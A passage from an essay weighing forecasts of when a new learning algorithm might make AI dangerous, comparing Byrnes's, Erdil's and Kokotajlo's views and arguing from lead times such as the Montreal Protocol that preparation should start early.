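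But in June 2025 Byrnes put the discovery "probably" 5 to 25 years away and doubted that it would take less than five. So on whether AI will be a threat by 2030, he is closer to the doubters than his tone suggests. He differs from Bouchard mainly in thinking that not knowing the date is no reason to feel safe.

Byrnes is right on that point, as a small calculation shows. Suppose we think it equally likely that the yearly chance of the discovery is 10% or 1%. The chance of the discovery in the next four years is then about 19%. If ten years pass without it, the lower rate becomes more plausible, but the chance for the following four years is still 12%, so the risk has fallen by only about a third. If progress were gradual, we could measure its pace over a decade and know roughly how far there was left to go.

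The Riemann hypothesis illustrates how a long record of failure can be a poor guide to when a problem will be solved. In 2025, Byrnes cited it as a problem that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize but might still have a simple proof. It had then been open for 166 years, and it was proved a year later.

Mathematics may be a misleading comparison, because a learning algorithm, unlike a proof, can partly work. A commenter on Byrnes's essay makes this objection, arguing that developers would find a clumsy version of such an algorithm first, combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters, so its effects would show up in the ordinary trends. The commenter adds that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one.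 The commenter therefore expects AI to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

This seems more likely than Byrnes's version, since companies with enormous data centres would immediately try any promising method on them. But it would give only a year or two of warning instead of none, far less than the decades that a slow trend seems to imply.

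Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research tools, in the same category as search engines and programming software, also looks doubtful. Claude now leads some of Anthropic's AI research, so language models could well help to find the missing algorithm. If they do, his range of 5 to 25 years would be too long.

### What a threat in 2040 would mean for work now

Even if the doubters are right about the near term and the danger arrives around 2040, Byrnes finds it absurd to treat the delay as a reason to relax, because people routinely plan 25 years ahead for pensions, infrastructure and the climate.

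How early to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes. In 1974, chemists warned that certain refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. The problem had a clear cause, and industry found substitutes. If work on an AI treaty began today and took the same 13 years, governments would sign it at the end of 2039.

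Forecasters whose expected date is 2040 usually also see a good chance of an earlier one. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%. Someone who planned only for the median would be unprepared if that happened.

Preparation can start too early, however. Safety methods designed for language models might not work on a different kind of learner. Byrnes also thinks that rules for giant data centres would achieve little if tens of thousands of groups could train a dangerous system on cheap hardware. Some work has to wait until the design is known, which in his view leaves at most two years to do it. Anything that takes longer, such as negotiating a treaty or training inspectors, has to begin before the design is known.

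The date matters more for measures with serious downsides. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo wants companies to slow down substantially now. But Patel reports that they agreed on more than he had expected. He says both think the world needs a workable plan whichever forecast is right, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the plan might require a global treaty.
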